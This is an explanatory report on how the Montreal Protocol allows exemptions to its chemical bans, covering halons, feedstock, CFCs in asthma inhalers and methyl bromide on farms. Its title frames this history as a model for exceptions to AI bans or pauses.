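# Montreal Protocol exemptions as a model for exceptions to AI bans and pauses

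## How the Montreal Protocol allows exceptions to its bans

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty under which governments agreed to limit, and later to stop, the manufacture of chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. When they set the dates for stopping, they also gave themselves a way to approve small amounts for uses that had no substitute yet. That experience bears on whether states could ban or pause some kinds of AI development and still allow a few valuable uses without undoing the ban. Some proposed AI bans already contain exceptions. Governments have three decades of practice with exceptions under the ozone treaty, and in that time some shrank to nothing while others grew.

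### What the treaty bans, and who decides

Scientists warned in the early 1970s that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could damage the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Governments responded in stages, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–17 July 2026* (2026). A 1985 convention committed them to monitoring and research, but not to cuts. The Protocol followed in September 1987. It limited halons, a family of fire-extinguishing gases, and some CFCs in developed countries, and gave developing countries a grace period. The treaty now has 198 member states, known as Parties, and their annual Meeting of the Parties can tighten the limits on a listed chemical without waiting for each state to ratify the change. The Ozone Secretariat, the treaty's permanent office, reports that the Parties had phased out 99.5% of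 ozone-depleting substances by November 2026.

The treaty limits production and "consumption", which it defines as production plus imports minus exports. These limits don't cover use, so a company can keep using recycled material or a stockpile from before the phase-out until it runs out, without an exemption.

The Protocol's early limits were caps and partial cuts, so users who struggled to replace a chemical could still buy from the remaining production. At their fourth meeting, in Copenhagen in 1992, the Parties set the limit for developed countries at zero, from January 1994 for halons and from January 1996 for CFCs and several other chemicals. Because a zero limit leaves no production to buy from, each article that sets one includes an exception in the same paragraph as the ban. Zero applies "save to the extent that the Parties decide to permit" production for uses they agree to be essential.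 The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), the expert body that advises the Parties, reprints the articles in an appendix to its *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2009). The Parties decide on exceptions together, so no government can exempt itself.

### The test for an essential use

The Copenhagen meeting also defined "essential" uses. Under the Ozone Secretariat's official text of *Decision IV/25*, a use qualifies only if it is necessary for health or safety, or "critical for the functioning of society", including cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no available alternative that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

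Even for an essential use, the Parties should permit new production only if users have taken every economically feasible step to minimise the use and its emissions, and only if existing stocks, banked or recycled, cannot supply enough of the chemical at the right quality.

"Critical for the functioning of society" is a loose phrase that could cover many uses. In practice, whether a use qualified seems to have depended mostly on the conditions about alternatives and stocks. By 2009 TEAP had recommended production for only a few uses: asthma inhalers and similar devices, some cleaning and bonding work on Space Shuttle rocket motors, laboratory work, and one type of halon for fire fighting in Russia. It had declined to recommend production for servicing refrigeration equipment. Few people would call refrigeration unimportant, so TEAP presumably declined because substitutes and recycled supplies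 were available.

### One nomination, from application to report

Under the timetable in the TEAP handbook, a company that wanted newly made CFCs in 2011, for example to fill inhalers, had to apply to its own government in September or October 2009. Companies cannot approach the treaty bodies themselves. The government reviewed the application in November and December and could decline to take it further. If it agreed, it sent a formal request, called a nomination, to the Ozone Secretariat by 31 January 2010. A later nomination was held over until the following year.

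The nomination had to specify the substance, quantity, quality and years. TEAP would not evaluate a nomination that requested no specific amount, even if the use was worthy. The nomination also had to explain why health, safety or the functioning of society depended on the use, which alternatives the applicant had investigated, and why each one fell short. The government had to describe the measures proposed to cut emissions, including equipment design and maintenance, and the efforts made to find stockpiled or recycled material at home and abroad. If a regulation required the chemical, the government had to supply the regulation and the regulator's contact details, and describe any efforts to change the rule. Nominations for inhalers had to answer additional questions.

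The Secretariat passed the nomination to TEAP, which assigned it to one of its technical committees, in this case the medical one. Committee members assessed the nomination and then discussed it together. They could question experts named by the government, and on some nominations they visited the factories. By 30 April 2010 TEAP, whose role was advisory, either recommended the nomination or reported that it was unable to. In June or July a working group open to all the Parties reviewed the report and proposed a decision. Governments made the final decision at the Meeting of the Parties, between September and November, and could attach conditions.

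The exemption covered a fixed quantity of one substance over a fixed period. The government then authorised the company to acquire it, but the company had to find a willing supplier because the exemption did not require anyone to make the chemical. The government had to send the Secretariat a report accounting for the exempted production by 31 January 2012. TEAP reviewed the authorised quantities every year and checked every second year whether the use was still essential, so even a government with a multi-year approval had to keep its case up to date.

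This process took about fifteen months from first application to first delivery, which is slow for a factory that discovers a shortage. In an emergency, the Secretariat can authorise up to 20 tonnes between meetings after consulting TEAP, if possible by transferring part of an existing exemption. It then reports the case to the next Meeting of the Parties.

### Halons: essential uses and no new production

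The Parties first applied the test to halons, which were phased out two years before CFCs. Developed countries nominated halon uses for 1994, and the Parties approved none of them. In Decision V/14 in 1993, they concluded that "no level of production or consumption is necessary" to satisfy essential uses in developed countries in 1994. Their reasons, both taken from the test, were that feasible alternatives existed "for most applications" and that banked and recycled stocks held enough halon of sufficient quality. A year later they reached the same conclusion for 1995 in almost the same words.

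The Parties found that halon had substitutes "for most applications" and that the stockpile could supply the remaining uses, which they did not find to be trivial. This solution suits halon because it keeps for decades in a cylinder. It is much less clear that it would suit a banned product that can't be stored that way.

TEAP's *Report of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel* (2026) estimates that stocks of halon 1301 will run out in about 2035, give or take four years. Aircraft engines and cargo compartments still rely on the gas, and aircraft last about fifty years, so planes built in the coming decade will need it long after that date. New production would require an exemption. A nomination for one has to state a Party's needs year by year, but TEAP has warned that no individual Party will be able to work these out for civil aviation. It has suggested that the Parties consider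 whether the procedure needs changing. At a July 2026 meeting, India asked for a simpler process. Earth Negotiations Bulletin reported that the Parties closed the item without a decision and may reopen it in 2027.

The stockpile may have reduced the pressure to find a substitute. TEAP's fire experts gave the July meeting another reason for the delay: airlines and manufacturers are unwilling to commit to the leading candidate while regulators are still deciding whether to restrict a wider class of fluorinated chemicals that may include it.

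### Where the burden of proof falls

At each stage of this procedure, the people who want the chemical have to justify the exemption. If nobody files a nomination, the limit stays at zero. If the evidence is insufficient, TEAP cannot recommend the exemption. When an approval lapses, the limit returns to zero.

Edward Parson, a professor of environmental law at UCLA, built an argument on this feature in *How to Flip the Script for a Real Fossil Fuel Phaseout* (Legal Planet, 27 April 2026). The essay is about oil, gas and coal and does not discuss AI. Parson argues that companies fight a phase-out for as long as they believe that fighting can keep their business alive. Once they believe the end is coming, they put money and expertise into alternatives so as not to be the last ones left. He says this happened with CFCs, for which substitutes were not ready when governments first acted, contrary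 to what people often say.

In Parson's account, exemptions make governments less likely to abandon a deadline because parts of it are impossible to meet. The Protocol allowed small amounts of banned chemicals for essential uses with no alternative, for a limited time and under impartial technical review, and this let the phase-out "bend without breaking". Parson contrasts this with climate policy, where advocates of a phase-out have had to show in advance that it is necessary, feasible, cheap and harmless to everyone. He would phase out fossil fuels except where someone shows that a specific use or amount must continue.

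The mechanism is plausible, and the halon refusals fit it well. But the Legal Planet essay is a short piece of advocacy, and it doesn't measure how much the exemptions contributed compared with the deadlines or the fund that pays developing countries' costs. It also leaves out the part of the treaty that reverses the burden of proof.

### Exceptions that nobody has to renew

Some whole categories of use are exempt from the limits, so they need no nomination or case-by-case approval of amounts. These may be called standing exemptions. One covers quarantine treatment with the pesticide methyl bromide, and the largest covers feedstock.

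The exemption for laboratory uses is a middle case. Starting in 1996, the Parties exempted these uses as a group, without vetting each laboratory, but they gave the exemption an end date and removed some uses over time. From 2002 it no longer covered tests for oil in water, tests for tar in road-paving materials, or forensic fingerprinting. A government that still wanted the chemicals for one of these uses could file an ordinary nomination.

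Feedstock, a chemical that a factory turns into another chemical, has no such schedule. HCFC-22, a controlled substance, is used mainly to make fluoropolymers such as PTFE, the coating on non-stick pans. Ferris (2026), in *Ozone Governance and Feedstocks*, traces the exemption to a 1989 decision and then to a 1990 amendment that subtracts from "production" any amount "entirely used as feedstock". Because feedstock doesn't count as production, no Party has to apply for the exemption, but governments must still report the quantities. For Ferris, a lawyer at the Institute for Governance & Sustainable Development, an environmental NGO, this is why feedstock is "exempted" and not "excluded": it remains under the treaty, and the Parties can still change its terms.

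The negotiators assumed that the reaction uses up nearly all feedstock. In the 1990s TEAP estimated that well-run plants lost about 0.5% of production, and it expected total emissions to fall. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer*, estimated typical losses at 3.6% and found that total emissions had not fallen as expected. Most of the losses occur during production and the rest during distribution and conversion. Feedstock use also rose by 163% between 2000 and 2024.

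They then projected how this would affect the ozone layer, using as their measure the year when ozone-destroying chemicals in the mid-latitude stratosphere return to their 1980 level.

| Feedstock losses from 2024 onward | Return to the 1980 level |
|---|---|
| Present rates (typically 3.6%) | 2073 |
| 0.5%, as TEAP estimated in the 1990s | 2066 |
| None | 2065 |

The delay in the ozone layer's recovery is about seven years, with a range of six to eleven. At the loss rate the negotiators assumed, the feedstock exemption would have delayed recovery by about one year. The exemption was defensible on that assumption, but it had no date on which it would expire unless someone showed that the assumption still held.

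TEAP gives the total reported for feedstock in 2024 as 1,947,949 tonnes, slightly below the 1,965,768 tonnes of 2023. If 3.6% were lost, about 70,000 tonnes a year would escape. The Secretariat's figure of 99.5% phased out cannot include any of this, because feedstock does not count as production.

*Narrow or Eliminate The Feedstock Exemption* (Andersen and Ferris, 13 July 2026) proposes bringing feedstock under review, which would in effect move the burden of proof to the chemical companies. The Parties could narrow the exemption by an ordinary decision, for example by cutting feedstock use 10% a year, or abolish it by amending the treaty. A time-limited essential-use exemption would then be a "safety valve" for any product important to society that manufacturers could not supply without fresh feedstock, and the 20-tonne emergency route would remain.

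Andersen and Ferris make the sorting sound easier than it would be. They describe the end products as mostly plastics "unimportant to society", but Reimann and colleagues list among them a polymer for electric-car batteries and the refrigerants that are replacing more powerful greenhouse gases. TEAP would have to weigh such uses one at a time, in an industry that takes in 990,395 tonnes of HCFC-22 a year, where an emergency allowance of 20 tonnes would make almost no difference. The projections also support a more modest remedy. If regulators held plants to losses of 0.5%, nearly all of the delay would be avoided without anyone having to decide which plastics matter. This would only partly answer Andersen and Ferris, who also blame the exemption for illegal trade, because cutting losses would not stop dealers from diverting feedstock to banned uses.

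The Parties have not taken up either course, and the 1990 definition still stands. In November 2025 they postponed a decision on feedstock. They met again in Kigali in November 2026, and the main outcomes the Ozone Secretariat announced included new funding for developing countries and approval of a technology for destroying old stocks, but no cut in feedstock use.

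## CFCs in asthma inhalers: an exemption that ended

Unlike feedstock, CFCs for asthma inhalers had to go through the nomination procedure repeatedly. Governments began requesting exemptions in 1994, before the ban took effect, and the last ones expired in the mid-2010s. This was later than almost everyone had forecast, and ending the exemption left patients worse off.

### Why inhalers used CFCs

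A metered-dose inhaler is a small pressurised can that sprays a measured dose of medicine for the patient to breathe in. One CFC supplied the pressure, and another dissolved the drug or kept it in suspension. The European Commission's *Strategy for the phaseout of CFCs in metered-dose inhalers* (1998) put world use at around 500 million inhalers and 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year, or about 20 grams per inhaler. Nearly all of the CFCs reached the atmosphere, because patients breathe the propellant back out.

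Manufacturers could not fill the same can with another gas, because the drug has to leave the inhaler as particles of the right size to reach the airways. The Commission called reproducing this without CFCs "a tough technical challenge". Drug companies began working together on the problem in 1989, according to Scientific American. They settled on hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not damage ozone. The first HFC inhaler for salbutamol, a drug for sudden asthma attacks that Americans call albuterol, went on sale in Britain in 1994. Regulators also had to approve each reformulated inhaler as safe and effective, and in Europe every member state ran its own review.

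Some patients already had an alternative in dry-powder inhalers, which need no propellant and made up as much as 85% of the market in parts of Scandinavia and the Netherlands. Elsewhere they often cost considerably more than generic spray inhalers, and some very young children had trouble using them. So the Parties kept approving CFCs for spray inhalers, even though a few countries had already largely switched to dry-powder inhalers.

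### How the amounts fell

The Commission recorded the amounts that the Parties approved for the European Community, then the world's largest maker of these inhalers. UNEP's *2010 Report of the Medical Technical Options Committee*, by the TEAP committee that assessed inhaler nominations, estimates the CFCs that manufacturers used worldwide. The two series measure different things, so the table shows that the amounts fell but does not give a single rate of decline.

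| Year | Measure | Tonnes of CFCs |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Approved for the European Community | 7,546 |
| 1997 | Approved for the European Community | 6,635 |
| 1998 | Approved for the European Community | 5,610 |
| 1999 | Approved for the European Community | 5,000 |
| 2009 | Used worldwide | about 2,300 |
| 2010 | Projected use worldwide | about 2,000 |

The forecasts were too optimistic. In 1997 TEAP expected developed countries to need very little CFC for inhalers by 2005, and a year later the Commission expected the Community to need none by 2003. In 2010 Russia and the United States were the only developed countries that still had not finished phasing out CFCs in inhalers.

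The ban on CFCs took effect in developing countries in January 2010, and after that they needed exemptions too. They accounted for about 1,700 of the 2,300 tonnes used in 2009. Price was one obstacle to switching, since HFC inhalers from multinational companies could cost more than CFC inhalers made locally. By 2010 manufacturers in developing countries were selling affordable HFC versions, and the committee expected most of these countries to have largely finished switching by the end of 2012. The exception was China, where use had been growing by 15–30% a year and was planned to stop in 2016.

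### How the Parties tightened the terms

UNEP's *Review of essential-use decisions* (2008) describes a series of decisions in which the Parties made nominations progressively harder to justify. In 1996 the Parties agreed that companies applying for an exemption would have to show that they were researching alternatives. The next year they required a transition strategy from every developed country that nominated CFCs for inhalers.

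Under Decision XII/2, adopted in 2000, any CFC inhaler that a developed country approved after 31 December 2000 would not count as essential unless that product itself met the test on health and alternatives. The Parties defined a "product" narrowly, by its brand or company, active ingredients and strength, so a company could not assume that the exemption for an old inhaler covered a new version of it. They also asked governments to cut their requests whenever a Party declared a drug or category of inhaler non-essential at home.

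This did nothing to remove the inhalers already on sale, and in 2002 the Parties noted "with concern" how slowly some countries were switching. In 2003, Decision XV/5 required each developed country to submit a plan by the summer of 2005, with a specific date after which it would stop nominating CFCs for salbutamol-only inhalers intended for developed countries. From the Parties' meeting that December, a country without a plan would get no CFCs for essential uses except through the emergency route.

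The Parties set no latest year, so a government could still choose a late date. But it could no longer renew its salbutamol request every year without saying when it would stop. For other drugs, the Parties asked only for dates "as soon as practicable". In 2005 they also required governments issuing CFCs to take existing stocks into account, so that no manufacturer held more than a year's supply.

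### Removing drugs from the American list

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decided which inhalers were essential, in consultation with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). The EPA then applied to the Parties each year for a specific amount of CFCs, according to the FDA's *International and Clean Air Act Information*.

In 1978, before the Montreal Protocol existed, the FDA banned CFC propellants in food, drugs, medical devices and cosmetics, except for a list of five uses. FDA's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designations* (2005) recounts that the 1978 rule had a procedure for adding uses but none for removing them. The agency was still adding uses in 1996 and did not create a removal procedure until 2002.

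Under the new procedure, a substitute for a CFC inhaler had to contain the same drug, treat the same condition by the same route, and be about as convenient to use. Manufacturers had to be able to make enough of it. The FDA also wanted adequate data on American patients' use of the substitute after its launch, and it had to find that patients who needed the CFC inhaler would be adequately served without it. For salbutamol, which several companies sold in CFC inhalers under separate approvals, the agency required two substitutes.

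The FDA had approved one HFC salbutamol inhaler in 1996 and another in 2001. It did not count a third, which reached the market only in December 2004, because there was too little experience with it. In April 2005 the agency set 31 December 2008 as the end date for the exemption for CFC salbutamol inhalers, and stated that this was also the date the United States had to give the Parties under Decision XV/5.

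GlaxoSmithKline (GSK), Schering-Plough and 3M had asked the FDA for an earlier end date, saying that they could make enough HFC inhalers by the end of 2005. But they supplied no construction schedules, and GSK's American plant was then making about 300,000 a year for a market that needed roughly 50 million. The FDA allowed three more years because a shortage could have killed people. It also believed that the law gave it no power to permit emergency sales of CFC inhalers once it had declared them non-essential. The end date came more than twelve years after the first American approval of a substitute.

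For the seven remaining inhaler designations, no company was selling a CFC-free inhaler with the same drug. The FDA therefore used a different test, described in the Federal Register's *Use of Ozone-Depleting Substances; Removal of Essential-Use Designation (Flunisolide, etc.)* (2010). Under this test, a company could not keep its exemption simply by never reformulating its product. An inhaler could keep its designation only if there were substantial technical barriers to making it without CFCs, it offered an important health benefit that patients could not get otherwise, and its emissions were insignificant or justified by that benefit.

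The FDA first proposed a single removal date for all seven inhalers, the end of 2009. After more than 4,000 comments, it staggered the dates from June 2010 to December 2013. The last two to go were a breath-triggered inhaler and one that combined two drugs. The FDA gave their users over three years to find alternatives with their doctors. According to EPA's *Exemptions for Essential Uses of Chlorofluorocarbons for Metered-Dose Inhalers*, all the former American uses have now moved to ozone-safe alternatives.

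### The final production run

As demand shrank, supplying the remaining users became harder. Inhalers need pharmaceutical-grade CFCs, and UNEP's *Response by TEAP and its MTOC to Decision XX/4* (2009) estimates that 25% to 50% of a plant's output does not meet that standard. Until the end of 2009, producers could sell the rejected material for other uses in developing countries. After that they would have to destroy it, and making less than about 200 tonnes at a plant might become impractical.

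TEAP's medical committee therefore proposed a final run, in which a plant would make several years' supply at once and then stop. In 2007 it suggested doing this in 2009, but the Parties put off the decision. In 2008 it suggested a run of around 2,000 tonnes in 2011, with a plant in Spain supplying most countries and China supplying itself. The committee advised against open-ended annual production because it would give inhaler makers no deadline and little incentive to switch. A single run risks producing too much or too little, since someone must estimate several years' demand in advance.

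In early 2009, the European Community banned all production of pharmaceutical-grade CFCs from January 2010, including production for export, which ruled out the Spanish plant. An American plant could have made CFCs, but exporting them would probably have required new regulations that might take over a year. China and India had suitable plants but had agreed to phase out production. Inhaler makers would also need up to six months to test and register a new supplier's CFCs. TEAP estimated that manufacturers would need about 2,300 tonnes in 2010 and another 3,700 tonnes before they finished, and it could not tell the Parties where this would come from.

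The problem had eased by the following year. The medical committee now thought that about 951 tonnes of stockpiled CFCs in the United States and Venezuela might last through 2012 if governments managed them carefully, with China producing CFCs for itself and Russia. Stocks could fill the gap because most of the remaining users were about to stop using CFCs, whereas aircraft will still need halons when halon stocks run out.

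### What American patients paid

The FDA knew that its decision would raise prices. In early 2004 a generic CFC salbutamol inhaler cost about $13.50 and an HFC inhaler about $39.50. The agency estimated that uninsured patients would pay an average of $95 more a year and that sales would fall by 1% or 2%. It did not think that patients would have to stop treatment, partly because some could buy fewer spare inhalers and the companies had programmes for people on low incomes.

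Anupam Jena, a physician and economist at Harvard, and colleagues studied the ban's effects using private insurance claims from 2004 to 2010 for 109,428 adults and 37,281 children with asthma. The average out-of-pocket payment per prescription rose from $13.60 in 2004 to $25.00 immediately after the ban, then fell to $21.00 by the end of 2010. After adjusting for age, sex, other illnesses and the usual inhaler cost in each patient's drug plan, they estimated that a $10 increase in the payment reduced inhaler use by 0.92 percentage points among adults and 0.54 among children. They found no effect on hospital admissions, emergency visits or outpatient visits for asthma.

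Inhaler use was already declining over those years, which makes a before-and-after comparison hard to interpret. *Impact of Copayment Changes on Children's Albuterol Inhaler Use and Costs* (Galbraith, Fung and colleagues, 2016) compared four health plans, only two of which raised patients' charges when the branded inhalers replaced generics. Monthly costs per child using the drug rose by $6.11 in the plans that raised charges and by $0.36 in the others, but the change in children's use did not differ significantly between the two groups.

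For insured patients, the switch cost money but did little measurable harm. Neither study covers people without insurance, a limitation that one of Jena's co-authors stressed in Harvard Medical School's *Out of Breath and Out of Pocket*. Uninsured patients faced the largest price increases and had the most reason to go without inhalers.

### Did the companies use the ban to raise prices?

Critics say the companies turned an environmental rule into a second monopoly. The original patents on salbutamol inhalers had expired in 1989, and by 1997 four generics were on sale in the United States. The ban removed them, while new patents protected the HFC versions. The first generic HFC version arrived only in 2020. Wouters, Feldman and Tu estimate in *Product Hopping in the Drug Industry* that the new inhalers brought in about $15 billion in American sales between 2007 and 2021. Several companies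 said they had spent $250 million to $400 million on development, a small fraction of those sales.

The industry's trade group, the International Pharmaceutical Aerosol Consortium, also spent $520,000 on lobbying from 2005 to 2010 and pressed other countries for similar bans, according to Mother Jones' *Why You're Paying More to Breathe* (2011). The consortium's lawyer told Undark, for *The Bill That Took My Breath Away*, that its members had not sought the phase-out or seen it as a commercial opportunity. The treaty did come first, but once the companies had replacements to sell, they had an interest in an early end to the old product.

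The ban's direct benefit to the ozone layer was small. By Wouters and colleagues' comparison, American inhalers released roughly 1,200 tonnes of CFCs a year, about 0.1% of the nearly 1.1 million tonnes emitted worldwide in 1986. The comparison is a little unfair, because other countries and industries had given up nearly all other CFCs by the time of the ban. The FDA argued more persuasively that if the United States went on selling CFC inhalers after adequate substitutes existed, other countries in the treaty might do the same with their own exempted products.

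Wouters and colleagues would have delayed the ban by several years, until generic HFC inhalers were closer to market. With hindsight, that would have meant keeping the exemption for about another decade and finding someone to make the CFCs. American patents and drug pricing contributed at least as much to the price increase as the ozone treaty did, and governments could have addressed those causes, for instance by negotiating prices before removing generic CFC inhalers.

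The issue may return, because HFCs are powerful greenhouse gases and manufacturers are now promoting inhalers with less effect on the climate. In 2016 the Parties agreed to limit HFCs and to lower the limits in steps, though not to zero. HFCs for inhalers count towards each country's limit and have no separate exemption under the treaty.

### Why this exemption closed

Substitutes were necessary, but their arrival did not end the exemption. Eight years after the FDA approved the first HFC salbutamol inhaler, cheap CFC generics still dominated the American market. The FDA then set its end date within the deadline of the Parties' Decision XV/5 and cited that decision as a reason. It is unclear how much longer the United States would have waited without the decision, but the slow progress before 2003 suggests that the deadline mattered.

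The exemption was probably also easier to end because the main manufacturers could profit without it. Two factories, one owned by Schering-Plough and the other by IVAX, made 95% of the CFC salbutamol inhalers sold in the United States. By the end of 2004 both companies had HFC versions on the market. The companies best placed to defend the exemption therefore had little reason to, and Schering-Plough asked the FDA for an end date three years earlier than the one the agency chose. This one case doesn't show whether the Parties could have ended the exemption against the wishes of manufacturers that had no replacement to sell.

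## Methyl bromide on farms and in quarantine: exemptions that grew large or stayed open

The growers who used methyl bromide had no replacement product to sell, unlike the main inhaler manufacturers, and many expected the ban to cost them money. The Parties gave them a separate exemption that was easier to qualify for. It covered about 16,050 tonnes in 2005, its first year, and the last approval ran until the end of 2025. Another, standing exemption for treating goods in international trade still covers about 8,000 tonnes a year.

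### What growers used it for

Methyl bromide is a colourless, odourless gas that kills insects, roundworms, fungi, weeds and rodents. According to EPA's *Methyl Bromide*, growers inject it about two feet into the soil before planting and cover the ground with plastic sheets, but 50% to 95% of it still reaches the atmosphere. One treatment kills many kinds of pests, while alternatives can be more selective. Steam, for example, works only for certain pests and soil types.

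The Parties brought methyl bromide under the treaty in 1992. The world had produced 66,000 tonnes in 1991, and about 80% of methyl bromide typically went into soil, according to Wayne Morrissey's *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Congressional Research Service, 2006). The United States consumed about 25,500 tonnes in 1991, which became the baseline for its cuts. Developed countries had to cut by 25% in 1999, 50% in 2001 and 70% in 2003, and reach zero in January 2005. Developing countries had until 2015.

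### A test based on market disruption

In 1997 the Parties agreed on the test for a "critical use". Under the UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6*, a use qualifies only if the requesting government determines that going without methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption" and that the user has no technically and economically feasible alternative suited to the crop and the circumstances. As with CFCs, the Parties should permit production only if users have minimised use and emissions and existing stocks are insufficient. Governments must also show that they are working to develop alternatives and get them approved.

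To qualify as essential, a use of CFCs had to be necessary for health, safety or the functioning of society. Under Decision IX/6, a use of methyl bromide could qualify as critical if losing the chemical would significantly disrupt a market, such as the market for strawberries. The Parties did not define a significant disruption and left that judgement to the government requesting the exemption. They asked TEAP to review the government's claims about alternatives, emissions, stocks and research, but not its claim of market disruption. In 2004 they only invited governments to explain how they had judged the disruption.

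Environmental groups had objected to this in 1997. PAN North America, a network that campaigns against pesticides, recalls in *Methyl Bromide Loophole for U.S. Prolongs Ozone Hole* their warning that economic criteria would allow more use on farms. The CFC test already covered whether alternatives were economically feasible. But an inhaler maker had to show a medical need before the cost of alternatives mattered, whereas a grower's need could itself be commercial.

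The Parties later listed the economic evidence a government should provide, including the price of methyl bromide and its alternatives, the change in revenue and the loss per hectare. They did not say how large a loss made an alternative infeasible. Figures for a single farm can also mislead. A grower who gives up methyl bromide alone may lose money to rivals who keep it, but if every grower gives it up and harvests fall, prices will rise and offset part of the loss. Imports from countries still using the gas would limit that rise, which is why American growers worried about foreign competition.

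### The first requests

Governments submitted more than 140 nominations for 2005. The table combines the totals in TEAP's *Evaluation of 2024 Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide and Related Issues* (2024) with the American figures in EPA's *2010 Critical Use Exemption Nominations from the Phaseout of Methyl Bromide*.

| Year of use | All Parties: requested (tonnes) | All Parties: approved (tonnes) | US: requested (% of 1991 baseline) | US: approved (% of 1991 baseline) |
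|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2005 | about 18,700 | about 16,050 | 39 | 37 |
| 2006 | about 15,600 | about 13,400 | 35 | 32 |
| 2007 | about 10,700 | 9,161 | 29 | 26 |
| 2008 | 8,298 | 6,990 | 23 | 21 |
| 2009 | 6,244 | 5,255 | 19.5 | 16.7 |

The Parties approved about 9,500 tonnes for the United States for 2005, or 59% of the total. The American share rose to about 81% by 2009 because other countries were giving up methyl bromide faster.

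In 2003 and 2004, the last two years before the ban, the United States could produce and import up to 30% of its baseline. For the first year of the ban, the Parties authorised exemptions for 37%. The ban with this exemption was looser than the cap it replaced, although the comparison isn't exact because users could take part of the exempted amount from stocks.

The request caused a crisis for the treaty. At the Parties' meeting in Nairobi in November 2003, some delegates questioned whether the American uses were essential, and the Parties put off the decision. According to Morrissey, President Bush and some members of Congress considered leaving the treaty. A bill in Congress would have supported American production for critical uses in 2006 and 2007 whether or not the Parties agreed, but it stalled in a subcommittee.

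At their first extraordinary meeting, held in Montreal in March 2004, the Parties approved exemptions for 2005. They attached conditions, which TEAP's *Handbook on Critical Use Nominations for Methyl Bromide* (2005) sets out. A government that made further requests had until February 2006 to submit a national strategy for phasing out its critical uses. The strategy should aim to avoid any increase in consumption, except in unforeseen circumstances, and explain how quickly growers might take up alternatives. It did not have to include an end date, although the Parties had required one for salbutamol inhalers a few months earlier.

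### Stockpiles and the American courts

The Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), an American environmental group, argued that the United States was ignoring the condition on existing stocks. NRDC writes in *A Bit of Good News for the Ozone Layer* that it found government data on three companies with large stockpiles, some of them in railway tank cars parked in California and Florida. According to NRDC, these stockpiles could have supplied growers without any new production.

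The Parties and the EPA did begin to count stocks. The Parties approved 26% of baseline for the United States in 2007. Of that, about 5,100 tonnes could be newly made or imported, and about 1,658 tonnes had to come from stocks. This reduced production but fell well short of what NRDC wanted, which was to use up the stockpile first.

NRDC sued the EPA in December 2004, arguing that the agency's rule for 2005 allowed more production than the Parties' decisions permitted. In August 2006, the federal appeals court in Washington held in *NRDC v. EPA* that it could not enforce those decisions. The Senate had approved the treaty, and Congress had implemented it through the Clean Air Act, but the court considered the Parties' later decisions political commitments between governments. The judges thought that treating them as binding law would raise serious constitutional problems, because it would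 let an international meeting make law for the United States.

The ruling left the ban in place because the zero limit was in the treaty and the Clean Air Act. But most of the safeguards on exemptions, including the rule on stocks, were in decisions of the Parties, which American citizens could not use to challenge their government in court. Other governments therefore had to press the United States to follow those safeguards when it next requested an exemption.

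### New rules for the reviewers

The Methyl Bromide Technical Options Committee (MBTOC), the TEAP committee that assesses these nominations, could recommend less than a government requested if it found alternatives were available. It relied partly on standard assumptions, such as how much gas a field needs. The Parties rewrote the committee's procedures at their meeting in Prague in November 2004.

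The UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Review of the working procedures and terms of reference* contains the new rules. The committee had to submit its standard assumptions to the Parties for approval every year, and had to set them aside when a government showed that its circumstances differed. If it proposed a cut, it had to cite evidence that alternatives worked in similar conditions and explain why they were affordable. The government could answer questions in March, meet the committee in July and send more evidence in August for a second assessment. The Parties also asked for agricultural economists on the committee, more members from developing countries, and declarations of interest from everyone.

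The government making the request still formally bore the burden of proof, and if it supplied too little information, the committee had to record that it was "unable to assess" the nomination. In practice, the committee now also had to prove its case for any cut it wanted. This requirement is fair to growers, since a mistaken cut could ruin a harvest, but it makes a small team of part-time experts argue against a government with far more staff and data.

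From 2005 to 2013, the Parties approved between 80% and 88% of the total requested each year. The United States received about 90% of what it requested in the early rounds. Over the same period, total requests fell by 96%, from about 18,700 tonnes to 741. The decline in exemptions therefore came mostly from governments asking for less, and only slightly from cuts to individual requests. The prospect of annual review may have encouraged governments to ask for less, although these figures don't measure that effect.

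### Did the United States abuse the exemption?

NRDC says governments and observers in 1997 expected "pinhole exceptions" for small uses that needed a couple more years. It blames the size of the American request on a few chemical companies and a small farm lobby. It points out that growers in Europe and Australia were replacing methyl bromide quickly while the United States was requesting exemptions for tobacco seedlings and golf-course turf. David Doniger of NRDC told PAN North America that the "critical" users alone were to receive more in 2005 than all American users had used in 2003.

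American growers replied that they had no affordable alternatives for some crops and pests. They wanted a "level playing field" with competitors in countries such as Mexico and Brazil, who could keep using the gas until 2015. The chemical companies said they could not foresee substitutes for every use in the near term. The EPA had screened 57 applications from growers, rejecting some and returning others for more information. It also pointed out that its exemption requests had fallen steadily as alternatives reached the market.

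The critics have the better case on the first requests. The EPA's *List of Critical Uses* names golf courses, tobacco, ginger, cocoa beans and pistachios among uses that had once qualified but no longer did. Refusing golf courses an exemption seems unlikely to have caused market disruption. Competition from Mexico is a better argument for the exemptions, but it applied to only some of these uses.

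NRDC is less convincing about what happened next. It credits the Obama administration with reversing the trend in requests, but the Bush administration had already reduced them from 39% of baseline for 2005 to 15.7% for 2010. It sent the 2010 request in January 2008. A refusal in 2004 might also have led the United States to leave the treaty. After the Parties accepted a large exemption, the United States stayed in the treaty and kept asking permission, for smaller amounts each year.

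### The last applicants

In 2014 the United States requested about three tonnes for 2016, all for treating cured pork and none for crops. That year the Parties approved a total of 484 tonnes for all countries. The total rose to 745 tonnes in 2015, when the ban reached developing countries and they could also apply for exemptions, and then fell again. Argentina, Australia, Canada and South Africa were among the countries still filing reports on their requests in the early 2020s.

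The final use was at a strawberry nursery on Prince Edward Island in Canada, which grew young plants to sell to other farms. Canada requested 5.261 tonnes every year from 2014 to 2021, so annual review alone did not keep the amount falling. For 2025 it requested 2.85 tonnes, MBTOC recommended the full amount, and the Parties approved it. UNEP Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/8*, adopted in 2024, also records Canada's commitment not to apply for 2026. Canada's pesticide regulator has since cancelled the use of methyl bromide on soil before planting, as Farms.com reported in *Do you use Methyl bromide and its associated end-use products?* (2025).

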